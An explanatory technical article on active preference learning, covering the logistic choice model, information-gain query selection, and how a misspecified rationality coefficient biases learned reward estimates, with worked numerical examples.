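# How adaptive querying near ties amplifies errors in an assumed model of human noise

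## Comparison queries, assumed noise and expected information gain

Active preference learning methods work out what a person wants by asking them to compare options. A computer system (the learner) shows the person two options, such as two routes for a delivery robot or two replies from a chatbot, and records which one they prefer. From the answers it fits a reward function, a formula that scores every option by how good it is for that person. The methods are "active" because the learner also chooses the questions. Roboticists adopted comparisons because people struggle to put a number on a robot's movement and often cannot demonstrate the right movement themselves, as Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) explain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. Chatbot developers also collect comparisons as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

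Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters a great deal. People also make mistakes, so the learner needs an assumption about how often they err and on which questions. That assumption determines both how far an answer moves the estimate and what the learner asks next. The resulting questions tend to cluster where the two options look almost equally good. Whether an error in the assumed noise grows, cancels out or stays small under such questioning depends on the kind of error and on how the learner uses the answers.

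### The logistic choice rule

Almost all of this work starts from one formula. Let Δ, the utility difference, stand for how much better the first option is than the second by the person's own reward function. Then

P(first preferred) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses between the options with equal probability, and when β is large they almost never err unless Δ is tiny.

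| βΔ | P(first preferred) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.982 |

The choice probability depends only on the product of β and Δ, so a careful person facing a small difference and a careless person facing a large one can have the same 88 per cent chance of choosing the better option.

Statisticians call the rule the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. In machine learning it is often called "Boltzmann rationality", a name from physics, and 1/β is called the temperature. A high temperature means noisy choices. Zhou and Biyik instead call β itself the temperature, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) divides the reward difference by a temperature τ, so a small τ makes choices less noisy.

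A learner that uses this formula assumes that the probability of an error depends only on the reward difference and falls smoothly as the difference grows. It also assumes that there is no range of small differences within which the person cannot tell the options apart.

### Rewards as weights on features

The learner cannot estimate a separate score for every possible option, so it usually describes options by features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and the relevant features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. A vector w gives the weight of each feature, and the reward of a movement is the weighted sum w·φ, where φ lists the movement's feature values. The utility difference between A and B is then Δ = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and learning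 the reward means learning w.

Comparisons reveal only the differences between options' scores, so adding ten points to every option doesn't change any answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain this limit in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Large reward models replace the hand-picked features with a neural network's internal representation of the text or movement, but they keep the same choice rule.

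### Reading one answer

The learner holds a probability distribution over possible weights. After an answer it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability that w gave to the answer, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w).

The result is the posterior. The person's true β is unknown, so the learner computes P(answer | w) from the logistic rule with an assumed coefficient β̂.

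Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, study delivery routes, where a customer may accept a cost to save a lot of time but refuse the same cost to save a little. A simpler case with one trade-off and one unknown number makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A customer finds an hour's delay with a payment of t dollars exactly as good as no delay and no payment. The learner estimates t by offering q dollars for the delay, which the customer accepts or refuses. The utility difference in favour of accepting is Δ = q − t, and the learner assumes the customer accepts with probability σ(β̂(q − t)).

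Suppose the learner allows only three values, $8, $10 and $12, considers them equally likely, and sets β̂ = 1 per dollar. It offers $10 and the customer accepts.

| t | Before | P(accept) if t is true | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.587 |
| $10 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| $12 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.079 |

The products sum to 0.5, the probability of acceptance that the learner predicted before it asked. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. The average estimate of t falls from $10 to about $8.98; a refusal would have raised it to $11.02. The value $10 keeps its old weight because the probability of acceptance if t is $10 is 0.5, the same as the learner's overall prediction. Acceptance is more likely than that if t is $8, so $8 gains weight, and less likely if t is $12, so $12 loses weight. These changes all come from the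 probabilities in the third column, which all depend on β̂ except the 0.500.

A grid is impractical with many features, so learners use random samples from the posterior instead. To speed up the sampling, Biyik and colleagues replace the logistic curve in the update with a simpler one that gives probability one to every weight vector that agrees with the answer.

### Scoring the next question

To choose a question, the learner gives each candidate an acquisition score and asks the one with the highest. The score that matters most here is expected information gain: the average reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward that the question promises. Entropy measures the uncertainty, H(w) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. For a question Q,

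EIG(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer to Q)].

The E stands for an average over the possible answers, each weighted by how likely the learner considers it.

In the payment example, the learner starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. An offer of $10 leaves 1.270 bits whichever way the customer answers, so its expected gain is 0.315 bits. The same calculation gives 0.194 bits for $12 and 0.007 bits for $16, which nearly everyone would accept under all three hypotheses, so the learner offers $10.

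For sampled weights, Zhou and Biyik and Merker and colleagues use the same approximation. With M samples from the posterior and y for the answer,

EIG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_w P(y | Q, w) · log₂ [ M · P(y | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(y | Q, w′) ].

Apart from the samples, the only ingredient is P(y | Q, w), the assumed noise model. The person does not appear in the formula at all until the answer comes in. (The same quantity equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the reward were known.)

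The learner scores possible questions, asks one, updates its posterior with the answer, and repeats from the new posterior. Zhou and Biyik run this loop for 60 questions on simulated control tasks. Merker and colleagues asked human participants ten questions per task and sampled the posterior again after every response, so each participant's earlier answers shaped the later questions. These learners look only one question ahead. Planning a whole sequence of questions optimally is computationally intractable in general, and Biyik and colleagues use the greedy choice because it works well in practice.

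### True ties and predicted ties

Ties can be defined by the person's rewards or by the learner's predictions. In a true tie, Δ = 0, so the two options are equally good by the person's own reward function. A query is a predicted tie when the learner's posterior gives each answer a probability of one half.

Early on, a predicted tie can be far from a true tie. In the example, $10 was a predicted tie. If the customer's real indifference point is $12 and the true β is 1 per dollar, the customer refuses $10 with probability 0.88. The true tie is an offer of $12, which the learner predicts the customer will accept with probability 0.79. As answers accumulate and the estimate of t becomes more accurate, predicted ties get closer to true ones.

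Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build their method on the idea that pairs with small reward differences are the most ambiguous and so the most informative to ask about. They also assume that no pair in the pool has a difference of exactly zero. This assumption is natural because their goal is to get the sign of every difference right, and a true tie has no sign. But it leaves open how a person answers when two options have equal reward.

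### Three ways for the model to be wrong

A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the way the answers are generated. Zhao and Jun work in the opposite, "realizable" setting, where some true parameter generates every answer through the assumed formula. Researchers can't count on this assumption outside a simulation, and it can fail in different ways.

The simplest error in the noise model is a wrong β. If the customer's true β is 0.5 per dollar but the learner assumes 1, no value of t fits, because changing t shifts the predicted acceptance curve left or right without changing its slope. This problem arises because the example's scale is fixed in dollars, and it can disappear when the weights may have any length. Zhao and Jun write the logistic rule without a β and leave the length of the weight vector free, so a noisier person is fitted with a shorter weight vector.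 Biyik and colleagues restrict w to length at most one, reasoning that doubling all the weights leaves the person's true ranking unchanged. Under the logistic rule, though, the length of w also controls the noise, so their learner can represent a person noisier than β = 1 but not a more reliable one.

A wrong account of indifference, by contrast, changes the shape of the curve. The customer may be unable to say whether an hour is worth $9 or $11 and may refuse any offer in between out of habit. The curve is then flat between those prices, which neither t nor β̂ can reproduce. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two states that a forced choice hides. One is plain indifference, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The other is conflict, as when it will hit either the person's mother or 1,000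 people, and the person has strong reasons on both sides but no settled way to weigh them. They show that Bradley–Terry is the special case in which all such indecision reduces to noise around a single score difference. Some interfaces offer an "about equal" answer, but most of the learners described here force a choice.

The third error is in the reward function class, the set of reward functions that the learner can express. If the customer charges $6 for an hour in the afternoon and $20 in the evening, a learner with one t for the whole day will be wrong however well it models noise. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) shows this effect in simulation, where a linear reward model stayed above 10 per cent error in predicting preferences while a more flexible model (a Gaussian process) kept improving under the same questioning. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based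 Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) deliberately tests on simulated people whose value functions the fitted model can never match, on the grounds that real applications would probably have the same mismatch.

Real answers will not always be this easy to classify. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people answer using only part of the relevant information. If someone ignores a feature, a learner that sees only the answers could wrongly conclude that the person gives it little weight, or that the answers are noisy.

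### Noise models fixed in advance

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the rationality coefficient is "typically treated as a fixed constant", and recent papers support this. Tung and colleagues use the logistic rule with no β, which amounts to β = 1, and limit the length of w in the same way as Biyik and colleagues. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) treats β as known and sets it to 1 in the main text, and covers the unknown case in an appendix. Merker and colleagues assign a coefficient to every feature before each question. If the robot asks the person to focus on certain features, those get a common value β₀ and all the others get zero. Otherwise, every feature gets β₀.

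The meaning of β = 1 depends on the units of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* notes that its reward differences never exceed 1 in size, so without a temperature the log-odds of any choice would stay between −1 and 1, and its probability between 0.27 and 0.73. The same limit applies in *Context Matters*, where Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people in which of two states a robot better respects some feature, score each state between 0 and 1, and apply the logistic rule with a slope of one. Their formula can never give an answer more than a 73 per cent chance, however obvious the comparison.

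Simulated tests seldom expose such choices. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik generate synthetic answers with the same Bradley–Terry rule that their learner assumes. Merker and colleagues likewise simulate a person who answers according to the robot's own formula.

One exception, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), estimates the rewards together with a β for each crowdworker, on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values describe workers who tend to pick the worse item. Another, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), also fits the noise scale to the answers. Horter and colleagues lower β for each comparison that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias, but they reweight existing datasets and so do not choose what to ask next.

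A constant noise level is hard to avoid, even in work that considers alternatives. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) calls a constant noise parameter "a common setting" and lists alternatives that vary with the distance between the two items, but each of these is also a formula chosen in advance. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which presents a system for personalising vibration feedback, accounts for the user's confidence in each answer. That confidence is unknown before the question is asked, so the system uses one nominal noise level whenever it calculates which question to ask.

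## Why information gain selects predicted ties

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote expected information gain in terms of the answer alone:

EIG(Q) = H(y | Q) − E_w[H(y | Q, w)].

Here y is the answer, and H(y | Q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights w, averaged over the posterior. This remaining uncertainty comes only from the learner's assumption that people sometimes err, so the subtracted term is a noise term. The formula matches the earlier definition because learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

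The rewritten version also takes less computation, because the learner no longer has to compute a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Flanigan and Si call it a standard rule and use it in their simulations, scoring a random pool of questions with 50 posterior samples.

### Uncertainty about the answer minus assumed noise

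When one answer has probability p, the entropy of the answer is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It peaks at one bit when p is one half, so the learner is most uncertain about the answer at a predicted tie. The noise term reduces the information gain, and it is large when the person would answer almost at random under most of the weights the learner considers plausible.

In the payment example, with its three possible prices of $8, $10 and $12, the two terms come out as follows.

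| Offer | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Noise term (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| $12 | 0.746 | 0.552 | 0.194 |
| $16 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.007 |

The $16 offer is the easiest for the customer, but the learner can already predict the answer. The $10 offer is the hardest on average, but it has the highest score because the three hypotheses' predictions differ most for it.

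The noise term matters because some comparisons are noisier than others. Under the logistic rule, the noise is greatest at true ties. Houlsby and colleagues note that an older method, maximum entropy sampling, ignores the term. This is harmless when every question is equally noisy, because the term is then the same for all of them.

Like the rest of the score, the noise term depends on the assumed model, not the actual person. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same decomposition to choose which questions about cause and effect to ask an expert, and it describes the term as the noise "of the expert model".

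### The score when the posterior is narrow

After many answers, the learner is fairly sure of every utility difference, which simplifies the score. For a given question, the posterior gives Δ a mean m and a small standard deviation s, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first option is p = σ(β̂m).

Near m, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope β̂p(1 − p). A spread of s in Δ therefore becomes a spread of about β̂p(1 − p)s in the predicted probability. The hypotheses' predictions differ most where the curve is steepest, at m = 0.

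The gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies. For a narrow spread, this gap is about half the curvature of the entropy function times the variance of the probability. With natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), the curvature has size 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the pieces gives

EIG ≈ ½ · [1/(p(1 − p))] · [β̂p(1 − p)s]² = ½β̂²s²σ(β̂m)(1 − σ(β̂m)).

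At a predicted tie, σ(β̂m)(1 − σ(β̂m)) reaches its maximum of one quarter, and the gain is approximately β̂²s²/8. This approximation holds only when β̂s is well below one. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) also uses a Taylor expansion of the entropy to compute the noise term for logistic comparisons.

The derivation shows why the penalty for noise does not drive the learner away from ties. An answer to a lopsided question is more informative per unit of disagreement between the hypotheses, hence the factor 1/(p(1 − p)). But the disagreement shrinks with the slope of the curve, and the gain depends on the square of the slope. With β̂ = 1 and s = 0.2, the gain at m = 0 is about 0.0072 bits. At m = 3 the question is much easier and the noise term falls from 0.99 bits to about 0.28, yet the gain is only about 0.0013 bits.

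The gain falls to half its peak when p(1 − p) = 1/8, which happens when the learner gives one option an 85 per cent chance, or |m| ≈ 1.76/β̂. If the learner estimates the customer's price at $10 with β̂ = 1 per dollar, every offer between $8.24 and $11.76 keeps at least half the maximum gain. With β̂ = 4, that range narrows to between $9.56 and $10.44. A learner that assumes a more reliable person therefore keeps its questions closer to the predicted tie.

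These bands assume that s is the same for every question. That holds for the payment example, where s is the uncertainty about t, but with several features s depends on the pair. Two nearly identical movements have a small s, because no plausible set of weights makes one much better than the other. Two very different movements, one faster and the other safer, can have a large s even when the learner expects the advantages to cancel. The second pair then has a much higher information gain, since doubling s quadruples the gain. A question with an 88 to 12 predicted split has the same gain as an evenly split one if its s is 1.54 times as large, and a higher gain if its s is larger still.

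*Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects comparisons for the reward models of language models by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data pin down a parameter. This leads to nearly the same preference as information gain. One of the paper's criteria, D-optimality, minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, which measures the size of the region where the weights plausibly lie. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, one more comparison divides this determinant by about 1 + β̂²s²p(1 − p), so D-optimality ranks single questions in the same order as the narrow-posterior formula.

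The factor s² counts all uncertainty about the weights, even uncertainty that doesn't affect what the learner later does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, call information gain the state-of-the-art method but criticise it for this. Many weight vectors lead to the same best behaviour, and some weights affect only a few of the options that matter, so the learner can waste questions on them. Their alternative scores a question by how much it should make the remaining plausible reward functions agree on a chosen measure, such as how they rank movements.

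### From easy ties to hard ones

A predicted tie can be an easy question for the person if the learner's hypotheses disagree strongly. Suppose the learner thinks the customer's price is either $4 or $16, with equal probability, and β̂ is again 1 per dollar. An offer of $10 is a predicted tie, but a $4 customer would accept it with probability 0.998 and a $16 customer would refuse it with the same probability. The answer therefore almost settles which price is correct, and the information gain is 0.975 bits. If the candidate prices are instead $9.90 and $10.10, the $10 offer is still a predicted tie, but either customer would answer almost at random, and the gain is only 0.002 bits.

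Houlsby and colleagues give a closed formula that covers the whole range between these cases. They use Gaussian noise, whose choice curve closely resembles the logistic one, and measure s in units of that noise. At a predicted tie their expression becomes

EIG ≈ 1 − C/√(s² + C²) bits, with C ≈ 1.04.

The information gain from querying a predicted tie is 0.90 bits when s = 10, 0.28 bits when s = 1, and less than 0.005 bits when s = 0.1.

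Early in questioning, s is large and many questions are close to predicted ties. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* approximates the predicted probability with a formula that becomes σ(β̂m/√(1 + πβ̂²s²/8)) when β̂ is included, so a larger s moves the prediction towards one half. For β̂ = 1 and m = 2, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first option is 0.87 when s = 0.5 but only 0.68 when s = 4. The noise term then determines which of the many near-even questions is selected, and it favours those that the person would find easy.

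As answers come in, s shrinks. If the posterior is correct, the true Δ usually lies within about two standard deviations of m, so when s is small, a predicted tie is usually close to a true tie. A customer whose true β is 1 per dollar and whose Δ lies one standard deviation from the predicted tie picks the better option 98 per cent of the time when s is $4, but 55 per cent of the time when s has fallen to 20 cents. By then the learner has no questions left that are both easy and informative, unless another pair offers a larger s. A learner with a wrong model can become equally confident, but its predicted ties need not approach the true ones.

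### Volume removal

Some learners rank questions only by how evenly the predicted answers split. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one such rule, uncertainty sampling, as a common approach for language models. This rule selects the pair of responses whose ranking the reward model is least confident about. For ranking items, *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) states the rule more simply as comparing the two items whose estimated scores are closest.

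In robotics a popular version was volume removal, which scores a question by how much probability Bayes' rule strips away before rescaling. When the customer accepted $10 in the payment example, the products summed to 0.5, so the answer removed half the volume. For a question with two options and a predicted probability p̄ of the first answer, the expected amount removed is

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

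This reaches its maximum of one half at every predicted tie, whatever the reason for the tie.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options maximises volume removal. With K options, the expected volume removed cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and K copies of the same option reach this bound because the person chooses each copy with probability 1/K. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the same 1/K, and rescaling restores the old posterior exactly, so the learner gains no information. Under information gain the same question scores zero, the lowest possible value, because the noise term cancels all the uncertainty about the answer.

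Volume removal still worked in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, which tends to make the search stop at a local optimum that may be more informative than the global one. Volume removal can still select questions that are hard to answer. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could answer it reliably.

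A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second also splits them in half. Suppose the person loses one unit of reward for each metre per second between the robot's speed and their ideal, and β̂ = 1. Volume removal then scores both questions at one half, but information gain is 0.007 bits for 4.9 against 5.1 and 0.74 bits for 2.5 against 7.5.

### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on four tasks: an abstract dynamical system, a simulated car, a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task, they simulated 100 people, each with a random weight vector, and let the learner choose from 500,000 pre-generated questions. They measured success by the average cosine between the true weights and samples from the posterior. The learner improved faster with information gain on all four tasks.

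The simulated people also made fewer mistakes under information gain than under volume removal. With forced choices, they averaged between 2.8 and 3.5 wrong answers per run under information gain, depending on the task, and between 5.1 and 6.0 under volume removal. The improvement was largest in the early questions, as expected if predicted ties start out easy and become hard. Allowing an "about equal" answer reduced the errors under both rules. But information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, so its questions were easy mainly by comparison with volume removal.

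The user study had 15 participants for the simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 forced-choice questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each answer, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

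Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs on the car task (p < 0.05) and the tossing task (p < 0.005), though the difference on the arm task was not significant. At the end, participants in the two simulated tasks compared a movement optimised for each learned reward and tended to prefer the one based on information gain (p < 0.05).

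This is decent evidence that subtracting the noise term helps real people, although the samples are small and the rule used for comparison has an ideal question with no right answer. The study used only one noise model, the logistic rule with β̂ = 1, so it cannot show how the benefit depends on β̂. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "limited by the accuracy of this model".

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) also withdrew their claim in the 2019 paper that choosing greedily by information gain comes provably close to the best sequence of questions. They say that no such guarantee exists, because information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, a mathematical property the proof would need when later questions depend on earlier answers.

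### When the learner assumes almost no noise

The protection against hard questions depends on β̂. As β̂ grows without limit, σ(β̂Δ) tends to one for every positive Δ and to zero for every negative one. Each weight vector then predicts an answer with certainty, however small the difference, and the noise term vanishes. The score reduces to h(P(Δ > 0)), the entropy of the preferred option across the plausible weight vectors. It is highest for any question that splits them evenly between the two options.

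The robot's two questions about speed show the change. The gains below use the same reward as before.

| β̂ | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s (bits) | 2.5 or 7.5 m/s (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

At β̂ = 100 the learner no longer has a reason to prefer the easier question. If the person's true β is closer to 1, the learner has badly overestimated how informative the harder question is. Identical options still score zero at any finite β̂, because Δ is exactly zero under every hypothesis, but nearly identical options can score highly once β̂ is high enough.

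Some learners use hard votes from the start. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, train several reward models and score a pair by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that rank the first option higher. This score and the entropy of the vote both fall as the split becomes less even, so they rank questions identically. A learner that uses this score chooses questions as if people never made mistakes, even though it may fit the answers with the logistic rule. In their experiments, choosing questions by disagreement between separately trained models outperformed the alternatives, including information gain, so ignoring noise when choosing questions does not always worsen results.

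Houlsby and colleagues found that how much noise hurts maximum entropy sampling depends on where the noise lies. On an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, maximum entropy sampling did poorly because it kept asking about those points. Choosing the question with the most balanced vote also did poorly. On many real datasets, maximum entropy sampling matched BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

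*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on noise when ranking essays and other student work. In simulations, choosing pairs by entropy recovered the rankings best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, choosing the pairs expected to separate the items' estimated scores most, relative to the remaining uncertainty, gave better point rankings.

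## What a wrong temperature does to the reading of an answer

The choice probability σ(βΔ) is most sensitive to β when the gap Δ between the options is intermediate, even though people err most often near ties. At a true tie, Δ = 0 and the probability is one half for every β, so even a learner with a badly wrong β̂ predicts the right split. When one option is far better, the person nearly always picks it under any plausible β, so a wrong β̂ again changes little.

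### Where the choice probability depends most on β

With p = σ(βΔ), the derivative of the choice probability is

∂p/∂β = Δ·p(1 − p).

Multiplying by β gives the change in probability per proportional change in β, z·p(1 − p), where z = βΔ. It is zero at the tie and peaks where z·tanh(z/2) = 1, at |z| ≈ 1.54. There the better option wins about 82 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent error in β̂ moves the prediction by about 2.2 percentage points.

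For larger errors the peak shifts. If β̂ is twice the true β, the gap between the predicted and the true probability is widest at about βΔ = 1.06:

| True βΔ | True P(better option) | Predicted with β̂ = 2β | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.018 |

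As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, doubling the temperature is equivalent to halving every difference in reward. A simulated person who labelled a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time would then do so only 75 per cent of the time.

### How much utility a lean in the answers implies

The slope of the curve with respect to the utility difference, ∂p/∂Δ = βp(1 − p), is greatest at the tie, where it reaches β/4. The learner works backwards from how often people choose an option to the utility difference that would produce that frequency. Near a tie, the learner counts each percentage point above 50 as about 0.04/β̂ units of utility. If a customer accepts an offer 55 per cent of the time, a learner with β̂ = 1 per dollar concludes that the offer exceeds the customer's price by 20 cents. With β̂ = 0.25 per dollar, it concludes that the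 difference is 80 cents.

Under the logistic rule, a wrong temperature causes the same proportional error at every distance from the tie. Given enough answers to one question, the learner infers a difference of (β/β̂)Δ, so doubling β̂ halves every inferred difference. The error in dollars is therefore smallest near the true tie.

A single answer gives no percentage, and in that case β̂ determines how much weight the answer gets. The table extends the payment example, in which the customer accepts a $10 offer, to two other values of β̂.

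| β̂ per dollar | Weight on $8 | Weight on $10 | Weight on $12 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.415 | 0.333 | 0.252 | $9.67 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 | $8.98 |
| 4 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.0002 | $8.67 |

The weight on $10 is the same for every β̂, because an offer of $10 is a true tie under that hypothesis. The other two prices put the customer $2 away from a tie, so their weights depend heavily on β̂. The reading of an answer to a predicted tie can therefore be very sensitive to the assumed temperature, even though an answer to a true tie has the same probability at every temperature.

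When the posterior is narrow, an answer near a predicted tie adds about β̂²/4 to the learner's precision (one over the variance). Doubling β̂ therefore makes each answer count four times as much. Ignoring the prior, after 100 answers near the tie the learner reports a standard deviation of 40 cents if β̂ = 0.5 and 20 cents if β̂ = 1.

### When the error only rescales the weights

A wrong β̂ doesn't have to distort what the learner thinks a person prefers. Suppose a person gives speed a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 4, with a true β of 0.5. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 fits weights of 1.5 and 2. These weights rank every option in the same order and predict every choice with the correct probability, because the logistic rule depends only on the product of β and the weights w. In general, the learner converges on (β/β̂)w, which has the correct direction and differs from w only in length.

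The same fact makes β impossible to estimate from ordinary comparisons alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that to identify β, researchers need a calibration reward, which is a reward function they already know the person is following.

Economists who study choices between products or journeys have long worked with this ambiguity. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that they can fix the noise scale and estimate all the weights, or fix one weight and estimate the noise scale. Both versions describe the same model. His example is the value of travel time, which is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. If a traveller's choices become noisier and both weights shrink by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. But if a higher income shrinks only the weight on cost, the value of travel time rises.

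The wrong scale can still cause problems if the learner later combines its reward with something measured in other units. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective for training a chatbot as the learned reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for departing from a reference model. A β̂ twice the true β halves the learned rewards, so the same τ penalizes departures twice as strongly relative to the reward.

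### A known unit: answers at a distance from the tie

The protection disappears when the unit of utility and β̂ are both fixed. In the payment example, a dollar is worth one unit, so the learner can't reduce the weight on money to account for a noisier customer. It has to change the estimated price instead.

Suppose the learner makes the same offer q many times to a customer whose true price is t. The customer accepts with probability σ(β(q − t)). The learner picks the estimate t̂ that reproduces the observed acceptance rate under its own β̂:

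β̂(q − t̂) = β(q − t).

Writing d = q − t for the signed distance of the offer from the true tie and rearranging gives

t̂ − t = d(1 − β/β̂).

If the true price is $12, the true β is 0.5 per dollar and the offer is $10, then d is −$2 and the customer accepts 27 per cent of the time.

| β̂ per dollar | Estimated price | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $14.00 | +$2.00 |
| 0.5 | $12.00 | 0 |
| 1 | $11.00 | −$1.00 |
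| 2 | $10.50 | −$1.50 |
| Very large | $10.00 | −$2.00 |

When β̂ is too high, the estimate moves towards the offered price. The learner assumes a careful customer, who would accept 27 per cent of the offers only if nearly indifferent, so it concludes that the customer's price is close to $10. When β̂ is too low, the estimate moves away from the offered price, past the customer's true price.

More answers at $10 don't correct the error. After 400 of them, a learner with β̂ = 1 estimates the customer's price at $11, with a standard deviation of about 11 cents, although the actual price is $12. At an offer of $11.90, the same β̂ would produce an error of only 5 cents.

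Underestimating β can also cause larger errors than overestimating it. Overestimating β can move the estimate no further than the offer, but underestimating it has no such limit. When the unit is known and there are many answers at one price, halving β̂ produces twice as much error as doubling it. This matters for the common advice to err on the low side, which comes from experiments with few answers and rewards of limited size.

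Hess describes how to avoid this problem by fixing the weight on cost and estimating the noise scale along with the other parameters. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* does the same for risky choices, by maximum likelihood. This requires answers at more than one price, because an acceptance rate of 27 per cent at $10 fits a reservation price of $11 with β = 1 as well as one of $12 with β = 0.5.

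### Fixed lengths and informative priors

Requiring the weight vector to have length one has a similar effect, but the error now turns the vector. Suppose a question's feature difference also has length one and makes an angle of 60° with the true weights, so Δ = cos 60° = 0.5. With β̂ = 2β, repeated answers to this question imply a difference of 0.25, which a weight vector of length one can produce only at an angle of 75.5°. The learner therefore turns the weights by 15.5°, towards indifference between the two options. With β̂ = β/2, the implied difference is 1, and the weights turn the full 60° to align with the feature difference. If the original angle is 87°, close to a true tie, doubling β̂ turns the weights by only 1.5°.

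An informative prior temporarily removes the protection. Suppose earlier customers have led the learner to expect weights of 2 for both speed and safety. The new person's true weights are 3 and 4, but with β̂ at twice the true β, the answers alone imply 1.5 and 2. If the prior and the answers count equally, the learner estimates 1.75 and 2, a ratio of 0.88. With the correct β̂ it would estimate 2.5 and 3, a ratio of 0.83, closer to the true 0.75. As answers accumulate, the prior matters less and the ratio approaches 0.75 in both cases, provided the length remains free.

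### Noise that varies between questions or people

Rescaling all the weights can correct only an error that affects every question equally. Suppose a person answers questions about speed carefully, with β = 2, and questions about packaging carelessly, with β = 0.5. If each question varies only one of these features, a learner that assumes β̂ = 1 for both will estimate the weight on speed at twice its true value and the weight on packaging at half. The ratio of the speed weight to the packaging weight is then four times too large, and rescaling both weights leaves that ratio unchanged.

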